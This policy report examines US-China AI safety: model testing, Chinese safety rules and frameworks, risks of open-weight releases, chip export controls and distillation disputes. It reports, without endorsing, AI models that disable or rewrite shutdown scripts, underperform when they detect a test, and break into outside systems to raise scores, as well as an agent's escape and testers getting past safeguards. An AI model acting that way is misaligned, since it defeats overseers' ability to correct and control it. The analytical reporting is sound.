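In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argues that the United States should focus on what Chinese models can already do and disregard how they compare with American ones. If a Chinese model can run a cyber campaign by itself, it threatens Americans whether or not an American model is better. Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI, thinks rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

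Remler is right about capabilities. An eight-month lag does not protect a hospital if the model from eight months ago could already break into its network, and K3's one success in ten is better evidence of that danger than its distance from the frontier. But the same reasoning applies to any country's models. Remler answers that the greatest risks come from the Chinese political system, which can compel companies to cooperate with its intelligence services. He therefore also counts censorship, surveillance, industrial dominance and other countries' dependence on Chinese technology. An American government may have good reason to worry about these risks, but a safety test can't measure most of them, and better safeguards would not reduce them.

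Remler's report also states in the present tense that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, but that finding is about a model from May 2025. A month after he published it, CAISI reported that the best-known attacks had all failed against GLM-5.2.

That result is some evidence that Chinese and American models are converging in risk. Chinese models are becoming more dangerous as they gain abilities that only American models had. Some are also becoming safer in other ways, because they are better at refusing harmful requests and resisting hijacking. These safety gains are less consistent. GLM-5.2 still answered many more biology questions than American models, and testers got past the safeguards of both K3 and GLM-5.3. The hacking risk from Chinese models has therefore probably grown since 2025, even where their refusals and resistance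 to hijacking have improved.

### What comparable tests would need

A fair comparison would test each model both on its own and as the service that the public uses. American open-weight models such as gpt-oss would be the natural match for Chinese models tested on their own. Testers would also have to pair models by release date, use the same requests in at least English and Chinese, and publish each model's compliance rate as well as the ratio between the rates. They would score political content separately.

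Even small differences in test set-up can affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report on the model and 24 per cent in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later. This difference is far smaller than the gap between K3 and the best American models, but it would be enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

Better tests of danger would measure uplift, or how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for such tests. Uplift tests need human volunteers and take longer than putting questions to a model, which is a problem because a new model comes out every few weeks.

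Delays in safety assessments are already a problem. Remler, a former State Department official, writes in Just Security that American testers examined R1 within a week of its release, but the results were then held up for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. He wants assessments within 72 hours. The joint report on K3 took a week. CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 appeared about five weeks after the model's launch and nearly three weeks after its weights became available for anyone to download.

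On the Chinese side, the main obstacles are that the tests cover only some risks and the results don't name the companies that fail. In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields and the safety of agents, bringing it much closer to what Western institutes test. But Concordia AI notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. The first results were for agents that run on users' own devices. These seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. Companies volunteer for CAICT's tests and receive certificates, and they might be less willing to take part if CAICT named those that failed.

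## What does the Chinese government mean by AI safety, and does it bind the labs?

Chinese officials use the word *anquan* for censoring what AI produces, for protecting the state and its supply chains and, increasingly, for preventing catastrophes such as a loss of control over AI. The binding rules deal mainly with content. The government has issued detailed guidance on catastrophic risks, but no published rule requires a lab to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or to stop training if it finds them.

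### The binding rules

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and meet its standards. The main standard took effect in November 2025. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, the standard requires companies to filter their training data and write at least 2,000 test questions. The questions must cover every language and type of content the service offers, and companies must update them at least once a month.

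The company also needs safeguards against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write sample questions that test, for example, whether a model recognises advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and said the government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's named some but also promoted government-sponsored ones.

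The filing requirement gives this standard much the same force as a law, because a company that fails it cannot legally launch its chatbot.

Companies must also label AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026 because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. The rules on AI companions, for example, ban AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

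The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but it changes nothing yet for the labs. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* calls the clause mainly a policy signal, because it creates no new duties for developers and does not address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also says the clause sets no detailed duties, but adds that it gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

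The ethics review measures of April 2026 come closest to regulating research itself, since an ethics committee can examine a project long before there is a product. A committee might well object to a dangerous model, but the measures set no capability level at which a lab has to stop.

The filing rules also leave out much of what a frontier lab does. They are based on the 2023 generative AI regulation, which covers services for the public in China, so a lab can train a model and use it in-house without filing anything.

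### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has issued a replacement every September since. The law firm Haynes Boone described version 1.0 as non-binding in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

Version 3.0 is not binding either. Regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, in an interview carried by 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding rules. Guidance can also become binding, as with the content standard, which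 had been in preparation since at least February 2024 and took effect 21 months later.

The framework's treatment of loss of control has changed most. In version 1.0, TC260 raised the distant possibility of a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. Even so, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called version 1.0 China's first such framework to cover frontier risks substantially. In version 2.0, the committee added that AI might first make a sudden "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The committee also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. A commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

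TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports that models have already disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately done worse when they detected a test, and broken into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The last resembles the escape of OpenAI's agent into Hugging Face's system in July. TC260 also writes that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction go beyond human control. The American lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" raised a similar concern.

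The framework covered misuse from the start. The English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists automated hacking among the risks, along with the danger that AI could make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier for non-experts to design. Version 2.0 gave more space to the risk that terrorists might obtain such knowledge from a model. The main advance in version 3.0 is on hacking. TC260 warns that people can now direct complex attacks in ordinary language, and adds a separate risk that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack another system.

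Version 1.0 said little about open models beyond the general point that flaws in a base model pass to the models built on it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models. In version 3.0, TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. Version 3.0 also lists prohibited acts in downloading and using open models, but these prohibitions apply to the people who use the weights, not to the lab that decides whether to release them.

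The government's priorities have stayed much the same. In 3.0, TC260 still calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". It proposes studying shared rules for catastrophic risks but doesn't contain any yet. It also lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as an AI safety risk, in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers. Few American safety researchers would group those two together, but *anquan* covers both. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the pairing of development and security to a 2014 declaration by Xi, and notes that the generative AI regulation also gives them equal emphasis. Webster thinks Chinese leaders know the two can conflict and insist on having both.

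The guidance on agents is more practical. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines under which developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. A 90-page TC260 report on agents lists 11 threats with a remedy for each. Concordia AI found that the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though some of the remedies would also help against loss of control.

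### What no Chinese rule requires yet

Suppose a Chinese lab is training a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. No published rule obliges the lab to:

- test for that ability before or during training
- pause or stop at a set level of danger
- publish a frontier safety framework
- let outside evaluators examine the model
- withhold the weights if the test results are bad.

Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, as The Straits Times notes, but do not require them to. A lab has to file a model before opening it to the Chinese public as a chatbot, and then faces a test that puts political content first. If the lab only releases the weights for download, it may not have to file.

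The United States has no general federal duty of this kind either, though California's framework law, SB 53, does bind large developers.

The Chinese government can still stop a lab without a rule written for the purpose, because it has many forms of leverage over companies. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), describes the export controls that Beijing proposed in October as a reminder that it could cut off the supply of open models. Such power is useful in an emergency, but labs cannot plan around unstated limits, and foreign governments cannot check whether those limits are applied.

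New rules may be coming. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to The Legal 500. Scholars have published their own drafts, including one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would create an AI regulator, special duties for developers of foundation models and licences for high-risk activities. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (November 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, described planned standards that would cover both development and deployment and address the possibility of AI escaping human control. The standards have no published text or starting date. If they become binding and apply during training, they will fill much of the gap.

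### A safety institute that does not test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. Some observers had instead expected the "supervision system" in the party's 2024 Third Plenum decision to become a Chinese AI safety institute with power to test models. The association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, examines the association's origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

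CnAISDA is made up of existing institutions, and its Chinese name includes the word for "network". Tsinghua University is at the centre and provides the address and telephone number. Other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Singer and colleagues think this design let the government avoid choosing between rival institutions. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes from existing bodies, so this structure alone does not show a lack of commitment.

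In 2025 CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers. It does not test models itself, although several members do, and it has imposed no binding requirements on developers. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but their exact relationship is unclear.

Singer and colleagues concluded that the experts behind CnAISDA seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably supports it mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions. The evidence fits this conclusion, since CnAISDA launched abroad, presented itself in English as China's version of a safety institute, and mostly represents China to foreigners. A government chiefly worried about dangerous models at home would have more use for a body that could test them. But motives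 can change once an institution exists, and CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

### Is the concern sincere?

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) makes the hopeful case by collecting statements. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. In the earliest speech it quotes, from July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The latest is Xi's call at WAIC in July 2026 for measures against loss of control. Premier Li Qiang had warned in June that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delay regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*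 (2026).

The collection shows that the concern is neither new nor confined to one official. It is weaker evidence of government policy, because MIRI chose statements that support its case, and several come from scholars, such as Yao and Zeng Yi, who do not set policy. Carnegie's researchers, who are more cautious, also see concern growing in official documents but do not think it has overtaken economic growth as a priority. According to an interview in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Chinese leaders before Mythos had put AI safety on the agenda but had not "made up their mind" about it.

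China Media Project thinks hopeful foreigners are reading their own meaning into *anquan*. Its best evidence is that ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge also contributed to the content standard, so by "safety" these companies may mean political censorship as well as preventing rogue AI. AI Frontiers suggests judging by conduct instead, by watching whether Chinese developers keep their pledges and whether CnAISDA takes on domestic work.

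These readings lead to different expectations. If concern about catastrophe is growing, we should expect Chinese officials to describe such risks in increasing detail, including in documents for their own companies, and eventually to give something up to reduce them. If China Media Project is right, we should expect the rules the state enforces in the name of safety to put political control first. If the AI Frontiers view is right, we can learn little from official warnings until behaviour changes.

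In early September 2026 China's AI regulator warned about both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, as Concordia AI reported on 10 September. This supports the first reading, because neither risk has much to do with censorship, so the warning cannot be attributed to a misunderstanding of *anquan*. The biological warning was not new. Framework 1.0 had already mentioned biological weapons, and a report from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, had pointed to possible misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, according to AI Safety in China.

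A more sceptical explanation is that the warning may have been timed to help set the tone for Xi's visit to Washington, due about two weeks later. This is less convincing for Framework 3.0, released on 14 September, because TC260 had also published both earlier versions in September.

Other statements that month fit China Media Project's view better. In an essay published on 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen also called American models such as Mythos a danger to China's critical infrastructure. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). But a country that is behind has reason to refuse a slowdown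 even if it takes the danger seriously, so the rejection isn't good evidence of insincerity.

The warnings therefore favour the hopeful reading, but the enforceable rules still look much as China Media Project would expect. A large government can produce both when technical experts write the guidance and the internet regulator has long policed content. Most likely, fear of catastrophe has influenced official guidance but has not yet persuaded leaders to slow their own companies.

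A binding duty would be better evidence of commitment than any speech, because it would require Chinese developers to spend time and money. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* proposes a usable benchmark, a Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53. It argues that American leaders will not take Li Qiang's speeches seriously while China's frontier companies are less open about safety than even xAI, the least open of the big American labs.

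## What follows from Chinese models being free to download?

An agreement on dangerous AI models can control an open-weight model only before its developer publishes the weights, because afterwards neither the developer nor its government can take the copies back. This matters most for China, whose developers publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. Openness has benefits, especially for countries with no frontier developer of their own, but most of them come from cheap, adequate models rather than from the few dangerous ones.

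### Why an agreement cannot reach copies already taken

Suppose the United States and China agree in June to keep models capable of serious cyberattacks away from anonymous users. An American company already offers such a model through its website, and a Chinese company published the weights of a similar one in March.

1. The American company can comply the same day by closing accounts. The Chinese company can delete its download page, but people who have copies can keep them and pass them on.
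2. Anyone with a copy can run it without the service's filters and alter it so that it stops refusing harmful requests.
3. The American company can watch for suspicious requests and report them. The Chinese company cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers.
4. If testers discover a new danger in July, the American company can change the model for every user at once. The Chinese company can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

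A freely downloadable model can keep circulating after its official download disappears. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The official download eventually disappeared, but the model still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists the same difficulties but also notes that open weights help researchers and companies with few resources. DeepSeek's plans show how little a developer can do after releasing a model. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company will follow news and research about its published models and take reports of problems.

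Some control remains over the hardware needed to run these models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even if each is compressed to half a byte. Just holding them takes 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Most criminals would have to rent that much equipment, and a cloud company can refuse a customer. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented computing power looks like one of them, though a weakening one, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, would fit on four H100s at the same compression.

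An agreement would also have to cover every capable developer, because anyone can download a model once one developer publishes it. If each of eight developers independently had a 10 per cent chance of publishing a model above the agreed limit in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent.

### The case for openness

In its December policy, DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and innovation, let outsiders examine how a model behaves, and let users keep their data under local control. It adds that defenders can adapt an open model to their needs and depend less on any single supplier.

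Chinese companies also have commercial reasons for releasing their models openly. Webster notes that a developer short of chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of them. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report hearing from people in the industry that Chinese customers pay little for text services, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Open models also help the state by expanding the domestic chip industry and spreading Chinese technical standards to poorer countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

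Cost is a strong argument for publishing good-enough models, but not for publishing every model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users liked R1 and V3 because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, not because they were the best at everything. A clinic that wants to summarise patient records loses little if the weights of a model that can break into company networks stay closed, and it probably couldn't afford to run that model anyway.

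Downloadable Chinese models give other countries some independence from a few American firms. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing later decides, so the fact that a release can't be recalled appeals to countries that fear losing access. The government can also keep its data at home. Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who "owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. That answers the worry about data going to China but not the worry about misuse, because criminals can also run the models on their own servers.

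A country that relies on new Chinese releases for updates has replaced one foreign supplier with another. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees the popularity of these models as Beijing's chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from India's Takshashila Institution, discusses the conditions under which Chinese firms might stop giving models away. Even so, Johanna Costigan points out in the same forum that Chinese offers of inclusion probably carry more weight in countries without frontier labs, which make up most of the world.

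Another benefit is that outsiders can examine the models. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers, whereas outsiders who want to test a closed model without its filters need the company's help. However, testers who find a fault after publication can warn people but can't repair the copies already downloaded.

The best evidence for publishing capable models is the Hugging Face incident in July. According to Graylin and colleagues, the responders turned to GLM-5.2 after a closed American model refused to help them with defence. An American company could have avoided this by approving trusted defenders in advance, but that helps only those who enrol before an attack, and a small foreign organisation may never be approved.

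### How much misuse involves Chinese models

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing that lets AI agents carry out an attack. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). An API lets programs use a hosted model, so the resellers were selling access to models that attackers could not download.

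This is good evidence that open models help attackers. It also suggests that closing the weights would cut off only part of the supply, since resellers would remain. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. So far, only the speed, scale and persistence of attacks have changed.

The phrase "open models" covers models from any country. Some attacks probably used Chinese ones, but there appears to be no public figure for the share. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Z.ai released its weights at the end of August, just before the rise began. But the timing is weak evidence of a link, and an attacker who wants a cheap model doesn't need the strongest one. A reliable count may never exist, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer.

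Transformer, writing about DeepSeek's older V3.2 model, said it knew of few concrete cases in which DeepSeek models had caused serious harm, apart from some reported cyberattacks. It also thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, so V3.2's record offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

### What Beijing has committed itself to

Concordia AI reported in May that Bessent described the bilateral talks as aimed at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. In July, Xi told WAIC to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Taken literally, the two positions conflict, because publishing a model's weights makes it available to every non-state actor at once.

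Xi's commitment to openness is looser than the English translation suggests. His phrase, 开源开放, means "open source and openness" and comes from China's 2017 AI plan, which predates today's language models. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, it is a broad term for sharing technology, not a guarantee that frontier models will always be open. In the same speech, Xi called for early-warning systems and measures against loss of control. Beijing could therefore close its most dangerous models without abandoning the slogan.

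China has been weighing the risks of open models against their benefits. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, published an essay on this on 30 September, titled *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?* Webster offers several reasons why officials have so far let the releases continue. Officials probably don't fear that dissidents will use open models to organise, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would have to use. China was also vulnerable to foreign hackers before these models existed, so officials may think the models change the threat without making it much worse.

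Webster's most interesting reason is that Chinese models trail American ones. A new danger will probably appear in an American model first, and Chinese officials can then block the next Chinese release. This makes sense as long as the American company discloses the danger and Beijing reacts within the four-to-eight-month lag. It would fail if a Chinese lab reached a dangerous ability first, or if an American lab discovered one in a model it kept secret.

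In October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Companies could not export 14 of the 40 at all and would need a licence to export the other 26, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports. It would cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

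That exemption makes equal sense for safety, because a developer can still monitor a hosted model, and for protecting trade secrets, because customers never get the model's parameters. When reports of such controls appeared in July, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's forum that she could not tell which motive was behind them. The motive matters because an official guarding trade secrets might approve a dangerous model that contains nothing secret.

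The controls have not ended open releases. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to an account linked to state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). AI Safety in China summed up the draft as "not the end of open weight". Registration lets the state object before a model is published but does not test the model's safety.

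Some companies have closed models without being told to. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API and kept Qwen 3.7 closed, then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 Max, while seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that host it. Webster thinks Alibaba closed the earlier models for commercial reasons, since it has a large cloud business to support. Lab leaders gave Graylin and colleagues the same explanation in July and said they were under no government pressure to close their weights. A Chinese company's decision to close a model is therefore weak evidence of safety concerns, unless the company gives a safety reason and acts on it, as MiniMax did in December.

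### Delays, tests and thresholds

A delay helps when defenders can use the time to repair something. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious software flaws, and selected partners with early access fix a tenth of the remaining ones each week. The two-week delay Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3 would leave 810 flaws for attackers to find. A 12-week delay would leave about 280. These numbers are invented, but two weeks seems short unless partners work very fast. A delay does much less against biological weapons, because defenders cannot fix people's vulnerability to disease in two weeks.

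Testing models before publication helps with both dangers, provided the testers examine the version people will download. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate the August version of V4 Pro. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the service's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Only users of the hosted service get the protection of those filters. Concordia AI published the results on 25 November, about three months after the model's release, so they can influence only later decisions. Testers should also try altering the model, since attackers will. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* recommends research into safeguards that survive such changes, including tamper-resistant designs and methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

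The strictest option is a capability threshold above which the weights stay closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced effectively, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. DeepSeek requires such evidence to be documented only for its top level, and its levels can drift upwards as competitors publish. To partly offset this drift, its staff must record how much a release adds to the existing risk for each danger and how much it contributes to a cumulative total, according to 程. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, and ChinaTechNews notes that it has not promised to publish its full safety analyses for top-level models.

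To decide which models to keep closed, two governments would need a fixed threshold that both could measure. For instance, they might agree to keep closed any model that completes a standard simulated attack on a company network in more than 20 per cent of attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to show whether its true success rate is above or below 20 per cent. Ten successes in 100 attempts would put the true rate between roughly 5 and 18 per cent, which is below the threshold. Running 100 attempts is affordable for a handful of leading models, but not for every release.

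Such a threshold would deprive Chinese companies of their main way of winning users abroad but barely affect American companies, which already keep their best models closed. Beijing would have good reason to ask for something in return, such as limits on what American companies may offer through their hosted services. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views Concordia AI summarised in May, insists on reciprocity and warns against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to treat open-source models as a threat.

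## How do chip controls and accusations of copying affect safety talks?

American chip controls and accusations of copying have not stopped Washington and Beijing from talking about AI safety, but they have given the two governments more to argue about. Washington's known concessions on chips have brought it revenue and calmer trade relations, but no safety commitments. In November 2026, Washington tightened the controls again by restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains.

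### How the controls work

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends a listed product to certain countries or customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether to grant one. Its rules also cover many products that foreign factories make with American technology, including the chips Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan.

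BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

The first rule, in October 2022, took account of both how fast chips calculate and how fast they exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower connections. R1 was trained on H800s. Since October 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Nvidia responded to the second rule with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400.

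Controls on chipmaking tools limit what Chinese factories can make in future. American pressure has kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced machines since 2019, and its better previous-generation machines since October 2023. According to Asia Times, Chinese chipmakers turned to second-hand mid-range machines.

A ban on American tools achieves little if a Japanese or Dutch company can sell an equivalent. The proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would bring allies' controls into line with American ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, as Fudan University notes. It was not yet law in mid-November, when *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) listed the bills before the Senate, including a proposal to make the Netherlands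 and Japan match American restrictions.

Until November the rules also had a large gap. They controlled shipments, so they did not apply to a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any.

### From the H20 to the November rule

Days before R1 came out, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

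The US government's policy on individual Nvidia chips changed within months. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales to China. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip, in return for 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules in January 2026 that required a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing.

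By the May summit, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 H200s. Their full allowances would have provided more than nine times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. But Fudan University reported later that month that Nvidia had not delivered any. It attributed the delay partly to Chinese fears that someone could tamper with the chips during their stop in the United States, and partly to Beijing's reluctance to depend on a supply that Washington could cut off. Trump gave a compatible explanation, saying that China wanted to develop its own chips.

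Washington also held back from adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A government panel had approved the additions in June, but the administration did not go ahead because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

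A scandal in November made further delay harder. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. Tang reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

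BIS released its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, as Trump's officials have done since a September executive order. With the rule in force, the main chip controls are:

| Where the chips go | What the rules require | Main exception |
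|---|---|---|
| Chinese-headquartered companies, in any country | A licence, as before | |
| Foreign data centres that supply such companies with a lot of computing power | A licence, decided case by case | Systems that recommend products or posts |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | A licence, because of the risk of diversion | American-headquartered companies, if the exporter reports the sale |

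BIS also made it harder for chip designers in some countries to show that the advanced chips they order from foreign factories fall outside the controls. But the same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

The data-centre control starts at 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s, counted across data centres that work as one. The 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1 would have been under the limit. But R1's base model took 2.8 million chip-hours, or five months on 760 chips, and newer models take far more. Labs can therefore still run experiments and refine models abroad without a licence, but training a frontier model that way is impractical.

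Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Moonshot expects to take 12 months or more between major releases, instead of its usual six, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Doubling the interval would make the company's newest model three months older on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Each model would probably also be further behind at release, because Moonshot would have less computing power to train it.

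### The dispute over copying

Developers often use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. American companies' terms forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

A developer that wants to copy a model's coding ability would typically:

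1. write many thousands of programming tasks
2. send them to the stronger model through numerous accounts or resellers, to avoid usage limits and detection
3. keep the answers that work
4. train its own model to produce similar ones.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek copying its models. In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, it added that people linked to DeepSeek had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It used internet addresses and account records to attribute over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

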